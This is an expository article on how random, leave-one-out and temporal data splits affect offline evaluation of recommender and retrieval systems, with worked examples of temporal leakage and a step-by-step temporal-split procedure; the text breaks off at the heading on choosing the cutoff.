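# Random, leave-one-out and temporal splits in the evaluation of retrieval and other predictive systems

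## Retrieval, held-out tests and the splits in common use

Retrieval is the task of ranking a large collection and returning the top few items for a user or a query. A search engine ranks documents against a typed query. A recommender system, which picks films on a streaming site or products in an online shop, has no typed query and ranks items using the person's past behaviour. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, place the two tasks on one scale of query vagueness, with recommendation as the case where the query is empty.

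A company can test whether a new system beats its old one by running both at once on different users and comparing clicks or sales. Such an A/B test usually takes weeks, and if the new system is bad, real customers are exposed to it the whole time. Most university researchers have no live platform. So most comparisons happen offline, on records of what users did in the past. The researcher hides some of the records, gives the system the rest, and counts how many of the hidden ones it finds. More than 70% of published recommender studies use offline evaluation, according to a 2023 review by Zangerle and Bauer cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

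The split is the rule for choosing which records to hold out. The same system gets different scores under different splits. The most popular splits can let a system use records from after the moment it is supposed to predict, which is one reason its offline score may not match its performance after deployment.

### From a log to a recommendation

An offline test uses an interaction log, a table of timestamped records that each pair a user with an item the user clicked, bought or rated. Most logs in current research hold only positive signals. In a log of films watched, for example, a missing row can mean that the user disliked the film or never heard of it.

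The usual way to turn a log into recommendations is collaborative filtering, which means learning from the behaviour of similar users. An early form of it, from the GroupLens news recommender of 1994, finds the users whose histories most resemble those of the user in question (the "neighbours") and adds up their votes. For a log of clicks the formula is

score(u, i) = sum over neighbours v of similarity(u, v) × r(v, i)

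where r(v, i) is 1 if neighbour v has interacted with item i and 0 if not. The system sorts the items by score, drops those the user already has, and returns the top of the list. Matrix factorisation, which became the favourite method in the 2000s, does without explicit neighbours: the program fits a short list of numbers for every user and every item, so that multiplying the two lists gives a high value where the log has a row. Neural recommenders put something more elaborate in place of the multiplication. In every version one user's recommendations depend on other users' rows. And a cold item, one with no interactions in the training data, gets no usable score from collaborative filtering alone.

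An offline test splits the log into parts. The system learns from the training set. The test set stays hidden until the end, and each interaction in it is a target that the system must predict. The researcher uses a validation set, also hidden from the system during training, to choose settings such as the number of neighbours. Without one, the researcher is tempted to pick settings that happen to suit the test set, which inflates the final score. Many researchers still do without one. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of recommenders that match each list to the mix of a user's past tastes, found that 47.9% of the papers used only training and test sets.

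Search researchers have less need to make their own splits, because a shared test collection usually comes with training and test queries, as Meng, McCreadie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models*. Assessors can also read a document and mark whether it answers a query, but they cannot judge whether a stranger would like a film. Recommendation researchers therefore have to use held-out rows in place of assessors' judgements, which partly explains why so much of the research on splits concerns recommenders.

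### Scoring a ranked list

Three scores are common in this literature, and all of them use only the top K places of the list, where K is often 10 or 20. Recall@K is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top K. Hit rate is the share of users with at least one held-out item in the top K. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives more weight to held-out items that rank higher. A held-out item at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and the score is the list's total divided by the total for a perfect list.

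Suppose a split hides two films for a user, and the system ranks one of them third and leaves the other out of its top five. Recall@5 is 1/2, and the user counts as a hit. The film in third place scores 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. A perfect list would rank the hidden films first and second and score 1 + 1/log₂(3) = 1.63, so NDCG@5 is 0.5/1.63 = 0.31. If a second user has one hidden film and the system misses it, that user scores zero on all three metrics. Averaged over the two users, Recall@5 is 0.25, hit rate is 0.5 and NDCG@5 is 0.15.

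When a split hides exactly one item per user, Recall@K and hit rate are equal. All three scores also depend on which items the system ranks. Some researchers have it rank the whole catalogue, while others have it rank only the target and a few dozen randomly chosen items, which is much easier. Mancino and colleagues treat that choice as separate from the split, and this distinction helps when comparing papers.

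### Five splits on one log

Ten records from three users are enough to see how the common splits differ.

| Row | Date | User | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 January | Ana | P |
| 2 | 10 January | Ana | Q |
| 3 | 20 January | Ben | P |
| 4 | 2 February | Ana | R |
| 5 | 14 February | Ben | Q |
| 6 | 1 March | Cleo | Q |
| 7 | 15 March | Ben | R |
| 8 | 5 April | Cleo | S |
| 9 | 20 April | Ben | S |
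| 10 | 10 May | Cleo | R |

Mancino and colleagues describe any split as a function that labels each row as training, validation, test or excluded. For most splits in use, the researcher either pools the whole log or takes each user's history separately, orders the rows randomly or by date, and holds out some number of them from the end. The table leaves out validation sets for simplicity.

| Split | What it does to this log | Test rows | Training rows later than at least one test row |
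|---|---|---|---|
| Random by interaction | Draws three of the ten rows by chance | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| Random by user | Draws one user by chance (here Ben) and takes all his rows | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Leave-one-out | Takes each user's last row | 4, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| By date within each user | Takes the later half of each user's rows, rounding down | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 8 |
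| Temporal, cutoff 31 March | Takes every row after the cutoff | 8, 9, 10 | none |

The random split by interaction, typically with 80% or 90% of the rows for training, ignores dates. It is the only one of the five splits that puts a test user's own later behaviour in the training set. The training rows include row 4, which comes after Ana's hidden row 2; rows 7 and 9, which come after Ben's hidden row 5; and row 10, which comes after Cleo's hidden row 8.

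*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines random splitting by user as choosing users at random and putting all their rows in the test set. Meng and colleagues call this a user split and find it rare, because many recommenders cannot serve a user who has no training rows. Some papers avoid this problem by putting part of each test user's history back into training. The name is ambiguous, since other researchers use "user-based" random splitting to mean drawing a random share of rows from every user's history.

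Leave-one-out uses each user's final interaction as the test target, and the usual extension uses the one before it for validation. It is practical because it leaves nearly the whole log for training and provides a test case for every user. Splitting by date within each user works the same way but holds out a share of each history, say the last 20%, instead of a single interaction. Both methods preserve time order within each user's history but not across users.

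Row 4, Ana's viewing of film R on 2 February, is an example. Under leave-one-out, the training set holds films P and Q for Ana; P, Q and R for Ben; and Q and S for Cleo. Cosine similarity, a common measure, divides the number of shared films by the square root of the product of the two history lengths. Ana's similarity is 2/√6 = 0.82 to Ben and 1/√4 = 0.50 to Cleo. Film R therefore scores 0.82 for her and film S 0.50, so the system ranks R first and records a hit. But Ben watched R only on 15 March. When Ana watched it, the log held only rows 1 to 3, none of which included R.

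A temporal split sets one cutoff for the whole dataset, with training data before it and test data after it. Because the cutoff is the same for every user, no training row is later than any test row. A validation set requires a second date. Rows up to the earlier date go to training, rows between the dates to validation, and later rows to the test. In the example, however, Ana has no rows after 31 March, so she drops out of the test. Film S first appears on 5 April, which makes it a cold item, so collaborative filtering could not have found the targets in rows 8 and 9. Only row 10 remains as a test it could pass. Many researchers delete rows like 8 and 9 after splitting, while others keep them to test how a system handles new items. Readers need to know which was done before comparing scores.

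### Other procedures with the name leave-one-out

Some researchers use leave-one-out to hold out a random interaction from each user instead of the last one. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates the choice of order from the choice of how much to hold out. It orders each user's history randomly or by date, and under each order holds out either a fixed share of the interactions or a single one. With random order, leave-one-out could hide row 1 of the example for Ana and train on rows 2 and 4, so it has all the weaknesses of a random split.

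Outside recommendation, "leave-one-out" usually means holding out one record, predicting it from all the others, and repeating this for every record in the collection. This is a natural test for systems that look up similar past cases, and it does not use dates.

Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, measured how much that matters for one such system. Operators of a power grid need to know how long a short circuit can last before the generators fall out of step, and simulating every possible fault is slow. Their method looks up earlier states of the grid with exactly the same lines switched on and off and reuses the simulated results. If the archive has no matching state, the method gives no estimate and the case goes to a full simulation. On seven months of records from ELES, the Slovenian transmission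 operator, they held out one grid state at a time and searched all the others, including later ones. They got an estimate for 73.47% of 322,823 records. When they searched only states from before the query, the figure fell to 56.34%.

Accuracy suffered less than coverage. On the records that got an estimate both ways, the mean error rose by 10.0%, from 0.0482 to 0.0530 seconds. Cerar and colleagues defend the unrestricted search as a measure of accuracy in hindsight, arguing that a later neighbour does not reveal the held-out state's own result. That seems right, but the neighbour would still not have been in the archive at the time. Switching patterns in this grid come in bursts, and those that occur more than once span a median of three hours from first state to last, so the opening states of a burst have no earlier state to match.

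In recommender research, "leave-one-out" on its own usually means holding out each user's last interaction, and it has that meaning below unless otherwise stated.

### How often researchers use each split

In *Are We Evaluating Rigorously?*, Sun, Yu and colleagues reviewed 85 recommendation papers. Ji and colleagues report that these papers came from leading conferences between 2017 and 2019, and that 53.7% used random splits, 28% leave-one-out and 12.3% a split at one point in time. Meng and colleagues looked at 17 papers that proposed well-known recommenders and found that eight used leave-one-out, some of them holding out a user's last shopping basket instead of a single item, and two used a temporal split.

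Sun (2023; not the Sun cited earlier), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, counted the papers at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, from 2020 to 2022. Of the 88 that described their set-up clearly, 30 used random splits, 22 leave-one-out, 17 a single cutoff, 15 a simulated live system and 4 a sliding window, in which the test period moves forward through the log. The leave-one-out group includes papers that held out each user's last few interactions, so it also covers splits by date within each user. The random and leave-one-out papers, 52 of the 88 (59%), had no timeline common to all users. The 15 simulations do respect the order of events, but Sun attributes this to the algorithms under study, mostly reinforcement learning, which need a simulated user to learn from.

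Practice is very different in sequential recommendation, which predicts a user's next item from the order of the earlier ones. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 papers on it from three conferences between 2022 and 2024. Leave-one-out was used in 77.3% of them, a temporal split in 16%, and a temporal split with targets suited to next-item prediction in the remaining 6.7%. About 23% therefore used the same cutoff time for all users.

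Mancino and colleagues made the widest count, coding 517 papers from 2001 to 2024. They counted paper–dataset pairs, 1,497 in all, so a paper that tests on five datasets counts five times.

| Count | What it covers | Random | Leave-one-out (last item) | Temporal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 85 recommendation papers, 2017–2019 | 53.7% | 28% | 12.3% | 6% |
| Sun | 88 RecSys papers, 2020–2022 | 34% | 25% (with splits by date within each user) | 19%, plus 5% sliding window | 17% simulation |
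| Gusak and colleagues | 75 sequential papers, 2022–2024 | none reported | 77.3% | 22.7% | none reported |
| Mancino and colleagues | 1,497 paper–dataset pairs, 2001–2024 | 35.8%, plus 21.2% random leave-one-out | 14.5% | at most 12.3% | 16.2% |

The top and bottom rows both show 12.3% only by coincidence. Mancino and colleagues count temporal splits and splits by date within each user as one category, so their figure is an upper limit for splits with a common cutoff. The 16.2% combines partitions inherited from a dataset or an earlier paper (8.4%), mixed procedures and cross-validation (4.1%), and papers that do not report the split (3.7%).

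The fall from 53.7% to 34% may not show progress away from random splits, because the two counts draw on different conferences and the choice of split varies greatly by topic. Mancino and colleagues report that random splits of one kind or another account for 80% of the pairs in collaborative filtering. In sequential recommendation, 75% use leave-one-out with the last item, close to what Gusak and colleagues found in a separate sample. In session-based recommendation, which works from a single visit to a site, 65% hold out by date, often the last day or week of the log. Recommenders built on large language models have no dominant split, with 35% leave-one-out, 25% random and 15% held out by date. Splits that take dates into account have become more common since about 2016, but Mancino and colleagues caution that part of this may reflect more papers on sequences and sessions.

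The reported shares of random and last-item leave-one-out are also less certain than they look. Meng and colleagues list NeuMF, a neural recommender that He and colleagues introduced in 2017, under last-item leave-one-out, but Mancino and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as an example of random evaluation. If Mancino and colleagues coded other papers the same way, some of the 21.2% in their random leave-one-out category belong with the 14.5% in the last-item category.

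*Calibrated Recommendations* reports that 27.1% of the papers it covers give no information about how the researchers divided the data, compared with the 3.7% that Mancino and colleagues found across the field. Even when the files for an inherited split are public, the rule that produced them is sometimes lost, so a later user may not know whether the original researcher chose the test rows at random or by date.

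## Why a split that mixes past and future gives the wrong estimate

Drawing test rows at random, rather than by date, gives a valid score only if the records are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave the joint probability of the whole log unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population meet this condition. Suppose a researcher picks 800 of 1,000 such records at random, trains a system on them and scores it on the other 200. The 1,001st record relates to the training records exactly as each of the 200 does, so the held-out score is an unbiased estimate of how the system will do on new records. Here "new" means independent of the training data and from the same distribution, as Arlot and Celisse explain in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009).

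Interaction logs rarely meet the condition. In their study of leakage, Ji and colleagues plotted ten years of film ratings, business reviews and Amazon reviews week by week. New items appeared and users dropped out throughout the decade, and the average user was active for less than four years. Sun adds that two identical rows can record different decisions. One customer buys a phone on its release day, and another buys it in its last weeks on sale, when an upgraded version is already available. The log shows the same item for both, though they chose from different sets of phones.

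In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) measure how often new viewing patterns appear. For each day, they count the pairs of consecutively viewed items that had never occurred before and divide by the number of visits that day. This ratio falls as the log grows but settles at a fairly high level, so people keep producing pairs that don't appear in the earlier data.

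### The gap in two terms

A company that puts a system into service on date T wants to know how the system, trained on records from before T, will score on records after T. Let M(f, D) be the average score of model f on the test records D. The model f_past has training records only from before T, while f_mix has training records from both sides of T. A random split gives M(f_mix, all), where "all" stands for held-out records from the whole period. The company needs M(f_past, future). Adding and subtracting the score of f_mix on the later records gives

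M(f_mix, all) - M(f_past, future) = [M(f_mix, all) - M(f_mix, future)] + [M(f_mix, future) - M(f_past, future)]

The first bracket compares one model on two test sets, so it measures whether the model does better or worse on records after T than on the average record. The second bracket compares two models on the same test set, so it measures what training on later data adds. Part of that gain comes from knowledge of the later period, which the deployed system could not have had. Part can come from having more training rows, because a random split often leaves more of them than a temporal split does. Researchers can separate the two by training both models on the same number of rows.

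For example, a most-popular recommender might show everyone the two items with the most clicks in the training data. Its score is the share of test clicks that fall on those two items. Suppose the log covers two months with 100 clicks each, and item D comes out on 1 February.

| Item | January clicks | February clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
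| D | not yet released | 55 | 55 |

Suppose for simplicity that a random split trains on 80% of the clicks and preserves each item's share exactly. The training counts are 72 for A, 36 for B, 8 for C and 44 for D, so the recommender shows A and D. Of the 40 test clicks, 18 are on A and 11 are on D, which gives a score of 29/40, or 72.5%. A company launching this recommender on 1 February would have had only the January counts, so the recommender would have shown A and B, which received 45 of February's 100 clicks.

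| Items shown | Training data | Score on both months | Score on January | Score on February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | Mixed | 72.5% | 70% | 75% |
| A and B | January only | 67.5% | 90% | 45% |

The random split therefore overstates the launch score by 72.5 - 45 = 27.5 points. The first term is 72.5 - 75 = -2.5, because the mixed list does slightly better in February than over the whole period. The make-up of the test set alone would have made the random split's estimate slightly too low. The second term is 75 - 45 = 30, all of which comes from information about D. The number of clicks doesn't contribute to the difference, since 100 clicks in the mixed proportions would also have put A and D on top.

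The gap generally differs between systems, so it can affect a comparison of two systems as well as their individual scores. On the random split, an editor who picks A and B by hand and never changes the list scores 67.5% and loses to the most-popular recommender by five points. On 1 February the recommender would have shown A and B as well, and the two would have tied. The recommender led only because it learned from February clicks, and a more flexible system could learn more from them. Hidasi and Czapp likewise say that when training and test data for real recommenders overlap in time, the problem gets easier by different amounts for different types of algorithm.

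Tuning on a split that mixes past and future makes the estimate worse. Li (2026) points out in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* that a researcher who tries many configurations and keeps the best will tend to choose the one that best exploits the later data. The bias in the reported score then moves towards the largest leakage bias among the candidates instead of the average.

### When mixing lowers the score

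The random split also understates January performance in the table by 20 points, for the same reason that it overstates February performance. The mixed list scores 70% on January's clicks because it gives one of its two places to D, which nobody could click on in January. A list based on clicks counted during January would have shown A and B and scored 90%.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose the company recounts all clicks every day, and each month's clicks arrive at a steady rate in the proportions shown. D overtakes B in the running total around February 19, two thirds of the way through the month. The recommender scores 45% before that and 75% afterwards, which averages 55% for February. Averaged with January's 90%, the true two-month score is 72.5%, exactly what the random split reports. Yet the split's estimate is 20 points too low for January and 20 points too high for February. The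 matching average is a coincidence of these numbers and would be of little use to a company planning for March.

*A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how leave-one-out can make the estimate too low. A film that came out after a user's last rating cannot be that user's target, so recommending it can never produce a hit. In the film-rating log MovieLens, users' last ratings are spread over many years, during which new films kept arriving. For a user who left early, a recommender that ranks the full catalogue may fill many of its top K places with films that came out years later.

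### Popularity needs a date

The most-popular recommender is the standard simple baseline, and 26% of the papers in Sun's count of recent conference work used it. Sun argues that it is badly defined unless all users share a timeline. The New York Times updates its best-seller list every week and Amazon updates its own every hour, and both count only recent sales. For the baseline, researchers instead count every interaction in the training set and apply one fixed ranking to every test case, whether the case dates from the first year of the log or the last.

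The meaning of "popular" depends on the split. Under leave-one-out, the counts cover nearly the entire log. Under a temporal split, they cover everything before the cutoff, so they contain no future data, but a click from ten years ago still counts as much as one from last week. In the two-month example, the most popular items are A and D under the random split and A and B under the temporal split. Counting only the past seven days, a week into February, gives D and B, which together receive 80% of that month's clicks. A paper that reports "most popular" without a date could mean any of these three pairs.

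Sun attributes the habit to a concern for fairness. Researchers want every system in a comparison to learn from the same training set, so they train the baseline on all of it too. A refreshed ranking would be easy to simulate, but it would use less data than the other systems.

In the popularity paper, Ji and colleagues tested how much the date matters. They took 20 years of MovieLens ratings, held out each user's last rating, and scored the 29,431 test cases that fell in the final five years. The usual baseline counted all training ratings. RecentPop counted only ratings from the month before each test case, and DecayPop counted ratings from the six months before, giving older months less weight.

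| Baseline | Hit rate at 10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| All training ratings | 0.0462 | 0.0248 |
| Past month (RecentPop) | 0.0845 | 0.0440 |
| Past six months, weighted (DecayPop) | 0.0843 | 0.0441 |

The dated versions score more than 70% higher, even though they use far less data and none from after the test case. When a paper reports that its new model beats the undated baseline, the split may therefore have weakened that baseline.

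RecentPop drops both later ratings and old ratings, so the figures do not show how much of the gain comes from dropping each. The website may also influence the ratings. In the tutorial slides *On Challenges of Evaluating Recommender Systems in Offline Setting*, Sun stresses that people on MovieLens mostly recall films they have already seen, prompted by the site. If the site prompts many people with the same films in the same month, a one-month count will partly reflect the site's choices.

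### How later records reach an earlier prediction

Under leave-one-out, other people's later records leak into the training data. For example, Ben watched film R in March, and that record helped the system predict that Ana would watch it in February. In their leakage study, Ji and colleagues describe a longer chain involving three users.

Suppose Dina and Emil have both rated a set of older films, and Emil and Faye have both rated a set of newer ones that all came out after Dina's last rating. A neighbour method scores films for Dina partly by Emil's ratings, including his ratings of films that did not exist when she left. With matrix factorisation, Faye's ratings can also affect Dina's recommendations, even though the two have rated no film in common. Because Dina's ratings resemble Emil's and Emil's resemble Faye's, the fitting procedure gives all three similar lists of numbers, which raises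 Faye's films in Dina's ranking. Ji and colleagues found that all four models they tested recommended such future items.

Only the cutoff date can prevent this leak, because every step in the chain looks legitimate within one user's history. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the learner. It proposes avoiding leakage through careful data management followed by a "learn-predict separation". For an interaction log, this means recording the date on which each piece of information became known and letting the learner use only information dated before the prediction. Leave-one-out separates the learning rows from the prediction rows by user and by order within each user's history, regardless of when the rows became available.

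The same rule applies to information that never appears as a row. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the example of normalising features over the training and test data together, which leaks information about the test set into training. The same thing would happen in recommendation if you computed each film's average rating over the whole log before splitting the rows by date, then used that average as a feature. The training rows would all predate the cutoff, but the averages would include ratings from after it.

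### Cross-validation on records that depend on each other

Statisticians who work on time series have argued about the same question for decades, mostly in terms of cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the records into k parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the rest, and averages the k scores. Researchers usually shuffle the records first, which makes the method a repeated random split.

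Li explains what makes shuffling so attractive with a short inequality. Let α be the smallest share of the data that any of the k training runs uses, β the share of the data that serves as a test record at some point, and Λ the largest share that any run takes from after one of its own test records. Then

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

Suppose a share p of the data comes before the earliest test record in the whole scheme. The tests can then cover at most 1 - p of the data. The run that tests this record can train on at most p from its past and Λ from its future, so α is at most p + Λ. Adding the two limits gives the inequality. Without future data, Λ = 0, so the training and test shares can add up to at most 1. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the data and tests on all of it, which is possible only by training on future data, with Λ at least 0.8.

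The harm from mixing past and future depends on how the records relate to each other. Li proves that the leakage bias at a test record is at most twice the largest possible loss, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how strongly the past still depends on what comes δ steps later. Here δ is the distance to the nearest later training record. The coefficient is zero for independent records, and the bound does not depend on the amount of future data.

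A simulation with pure noise shows the effect of distance. Li generated 3,000 days of random share returns and used moving averages of past returns to predict the sum of the next 20 days' returns. The model was the simplest neighbour method, which finds the training day with the most similar moving averages and copies its outcome. Because the returns are random, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes should be zero.

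| Procedure | Reported correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| Five folds, shuffled | +0.318 ± 0.012 |
| Five folds, each an unbroken block of days | +0.004 ± 0.012 |
| Repeated temporal split, 20-day gap | +0.017 ± 0.015 |
| Last 20% of days held out, 20-day gap | +0.044 ± 0.028 |

The most similar day is usually the day before or after. Its 20-day outcome shares 19 of its 20 returns with the test day's outcome, so a system that copies it appears to have skill. Shuffling puts such a neighbour in the training set for nearly every test day. Unbroken blocks use just as much future data, but only the days at the edges of a block have close neighbours outside it. When Li excluded every day within a certain distance of the test day, the false correlation fell from 0.340 with no exclusion to 0.071 at four days and about zero from 14 days on. A single held-out stretch at the end uses no future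 data, but its standard error is more than double that of the five-fold procedures, as the last row of the table shows.

Leaving a gap around each test record therefore prevents leakage through nearby records, but it doesn't correct for a changing population. In the January and February example, every click could be an independent draw from that month's shares. Li's coefficient and the bound on leakage bias would then both be zero, yet the random split would still be wrong by 27.5 points. The bound compares the model with one trained on fresh data from the same dates, including February, but the model the company launches on the first of the month won't have been trained on February data. Li writes of drift in general that a model trained on data from after a test record has already been exposed to the test conditions, and that only schemes that train strictly on the past avoid this.

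Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) defend standard k-fold cross-validation for purely autoregressive models in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction*. These models predict the next value of a series only from its own recent values. K-fold is valid for them if their errors are uncorrelated. This tends to be true when the model is flexible enough to contain a more appropriate model as a special case, which is common in machine learning. In the paper's experiments, k-fold did well against holding out the end of the series, which wastes data when the series is short.

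The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on whether the model's errors are uncorrelated across rows. If a model uses only the previous day to predict a series with a weekly pattern, its errors follow that pattern too, so the errors in the training rows carry information about the error in the test row. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) reports that standard cross-validation fails under this kind of misspecification and recommends leaving a gap around each test record. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) states that cross-validation underestimates the true error in such cases, but still recommends ordinary cross-validation as the better choice for short series, provided that the researcher checks that the models are not too simple.

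Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that even uncorrelated errors are not quite enough. Write each outcome as y = μ + ε, where μ is the part that the past determines and ε is the surprise. Let m be the prediction of μ by a model fitted without that record. The average cross-validation error is then

average of ε² + average of (μ - m)² - 2 × average of (m × ε) + a term whose expected value is zero

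Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the third term, m × ε, also has an expected value of zero. For independent records it does. In a series where each value depends on the one before, today's value is an input for predicting tomorrow's. The row for tomorrow is in the training set, so today's surprise affects the fitted model and its prediction for today, and the expected value of the term need not be zero. The last record in the series is an exception because no later row uses its value as an input, and the model for that record is the one a temporal split would train. Lusompa shows that the bias disappears as the series gets longer, but does not give its size for series of ordinary length, so the note qualifies the result of Bergmeir and colleagues without overturning it.

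Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation remains suitable despite correlation, and a correction for cases that don't meet it. In simulations and on real data, the correction substantially improved both the error estimates and the choice of model.

Little of this defence applies to recommenders. Li attributes the autoregressive result to the fact that some algorithms, including regression on a few recent values, cannot exploit the leak. A collaborative filter uses other records to make its predictions, so it is more like the neighbour method that appeared to have skill on noise. The catalogue also changes, and neither uncorrelated errors nor gaps solve that problem.

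### Where the order of records does not matter

If February had repeated January's shares and D had never appeared, the recommender would have shown A and B under both splits, every score in the example would have been 90%, and both terms of the gap would have been zero. So the case for a temporal split depends on how much the data change between training and use.

Whether a random split gives the wrong estimate also depends on the task. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that a random split hides records in the middle of a series, which turns forecasting into filling in missing values. Sometimes that is the actual task. For example, an archive that wants to estimate how its users would have rated the films they skipped between 2010 and 2015 can use ratings from before, during and after that period. A random split is the right test for this task, and a temporal split would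 discard evidence. The standard formulation in recommender research, predicting the empty cells of a table of users and items, describes the archive's problem, but the papers present their results as recommendations for the future.

Hidasi and Czapp accept random splits where preferences are long-term and mostly static. The date of a rating carries information even in MovieLens, which would seem to meet that condition because many of its users entered all their ratings in a single day and were largely recalling films from years before. The dated popularity counts did far better than the undated one there too.

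Mixing past and future is less risky in short logs. Hidasi and Czapp compared leave-one-out with a split by date on three online shopping logs, with test sets of matching size, and measured the share of item-to-item steps in the test data that also occurred in training. The share was clearly higher under leave-one-out on Rees46, which covers about two months, and RetailRocket, which covers about four and a half, so the leave-one-out test was easier. On Coveo, which covers 18 days, the two splits gave similar shares.

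Sun also expects the context in which users choose to change little within a one-week log from the shopping site Taobao, or within the six weeks of Microsoft's news dataset MIND. This is more doubtful for MIND, because most stories from the first week will have few readers by the sixth. Sun partly concedes this by noting that news is very sensitive to time.

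## How a temporal split is built, step by step

Where users and catalogues change, a temporal split imitates launching the system. Besides choosing a cutoff, the researcher must decide which later interactions count as targets, what data can be used to predict each one, and how to tune the system. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Sort all interactions by timestamp, across all users, and fix a rule for ties.
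2. Choose the test cutoff. Every later row goes to the test set.
3. Choose an earlier validation cutoff. Rows between the two cutoffs form the validation set, and the rest form the training set.
4. Restrict the items, features and filters to what existed at the moment of each prediction.
5. Choose the targets among the test rows, and choose validation targets in a matching way.
6. Train every candidate configuration on the training rows, score each on the validation targets and keep the best.
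7. Retrain the chosen configuration on all rows before the test cutoff.
8. Score the retrained model once on the test targets.

Researchers often place the cutoffs by quantile. The 0.9 quantile is the timestamp that 90% of the rows precede. In a log of 1,000,000 interactions, a test cutoff there leaves 100,000 rows for the test. A validation cutoff at the 0.9 quantile of the remaining 900,000 gives 90,000 validation rows and 810,000 training rows, and the model is retrained on all 900,000 in step 7. Some papers use a tenth of the whole log for validation, which gives 800,000 training rows, 100,000 validation rows and 100,000 test rows. These counts are exact only if the rows around each cutoff have different timestamps. If a log records only the day, all the rows from the cutoff day have to go to the same side.

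Most software covers only part of the procedure. Gusak and colleagues checked eight popular recommender toolkits. Seven can split by date, but only RecPack combines this with targets for next-item prediction.

### Choosing the targets

Suppose a user watched films A and B before the cutoff and C, D and E after it. Gusak and colleagues list five ways to turn the three later films into test cases.

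| Option | Target | Films the model sees first | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | E | A, B, C, D | One repeatable test per user | Favours the end of the test period |
| First | C | A, B | One repeatable test per user, close to the cutoff | Usually falls after a long pause |
| Random | One of C, D, E | Everything before the target | A cheap estimate of average performance | Needs several draws, or a published one |
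| Successive | C, then D, then E | Everything before each target | Average performance over the whole test period | One prediction per test row |
| All | C, D and E together | A, B | A test of one list meant to last the whole period | No longer a test of the next item |

The model receives C and D as input when it predicts E, although both come after the cutoff. This is not temporal leakage, because the training data still stop at the cutoff and a live recommender also uses a user's latest clicks between retrainings.

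The first interaction after the cutoff is an unusual target because the cutoff usually falls between a user's visits, so that interaction starts a new visit. In Zvuk, a log from a music streaming service, the median time between consecutive interactions is 14 seconds, but the median gap before the first interaction after the cutoff is four days. In MovieLens-20M, the two medians are 11 seconds and about 245 days.

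Successive targets come closest to how a sequential recommender works in service, but they require more computation. With a split at the 0.9 quantile, a MovieLens-20M test user has 108 held-out ratings on average, so the model makes that many predictions per user instead of one. Gusak and colleagues average the scores within each user first, so that heavy users don't dominate the result. They find that results from the last target or a random target agree well with those from successive targets, while results from the first target or all targets agree poorly.

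Some users appear only after the cutoff, so the model has no history from which to predict their first interaction. Gusak and colleagues skip that interaction as a target, and under the "all" option they leave such users out. Papers often omit details like these. Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026), in *SplitLight*, a toolkit for auditing logs and splits, therefore ask researchers to report which rows are used for training, which the model receives as input at prediction time, which are targets, and which are left out.

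They also show that scores under the same split can depend heavily on whether immediate repeats are kept. On Zvuk, 21.5% of the interactions repeat the track just before them. With a cutoff at the 0.9 quantile and last targets, a sequential recommender scored an NDCG@10 of 0.1529 when they deleted these repeats and 0.2653 when they kept them. The gain came from targets that were immediate repeats, which are easy to predict. On the other targets, the model trained with repeats scored only 0.1247.

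### Tuning and retraining

Gusak and colleagues compare three ways to build the validation set.

| Validation set | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| By date: the rows between the two cutoffs | Tuning under the same conditions as the test, with no leakage | The newest data before the test cutoff stay out of training |
| Each user's last item before the test cutoff | Tuning on nearly all users, with recent data in training | Validation targets spread over most of the log, 82% of its length on Amazon Beauty |
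| All rows of some randomly chosen users | Recent data and full histories for everyone else | A long validation period again, and a number of users to set |

The second and third options let the model train on rows from after some validation targets. This leakage can inflate the validation score and lead the researcher to pick the wrong configuration, but the test score still comes from a model trained on no data from after the test cutoff. On average, validation by date agrees best with the test, though only by a small margin.

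Validation by date does little harm to performance if the researcher then retrains on the training and validation rows. On Amazon Beauty, a log of product reviews, the widely used sequential recommender SASRec scored an NDCG@10 of 0.022 on successive targets after tuning by date, and 0.040 after retraining. With held-out users for validation, it scored 0.040 both before and after retraining. A researcher who skipped retraining (step 7) would have concluded that tuning by date nearly halves performance, when the model only lacked recent data.

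Retraining does not always help. On Diginetica, a log from a shopping site, it raised the score from 0.149 to 0.160 after tuning by date, but lowered it from 0.147 to 0.129 after tuning on each user's last item. The final run also has no validation set left for deciding when to stop, so the number of passes through the data has to come from the tuning run.

### Where to put the cutoff

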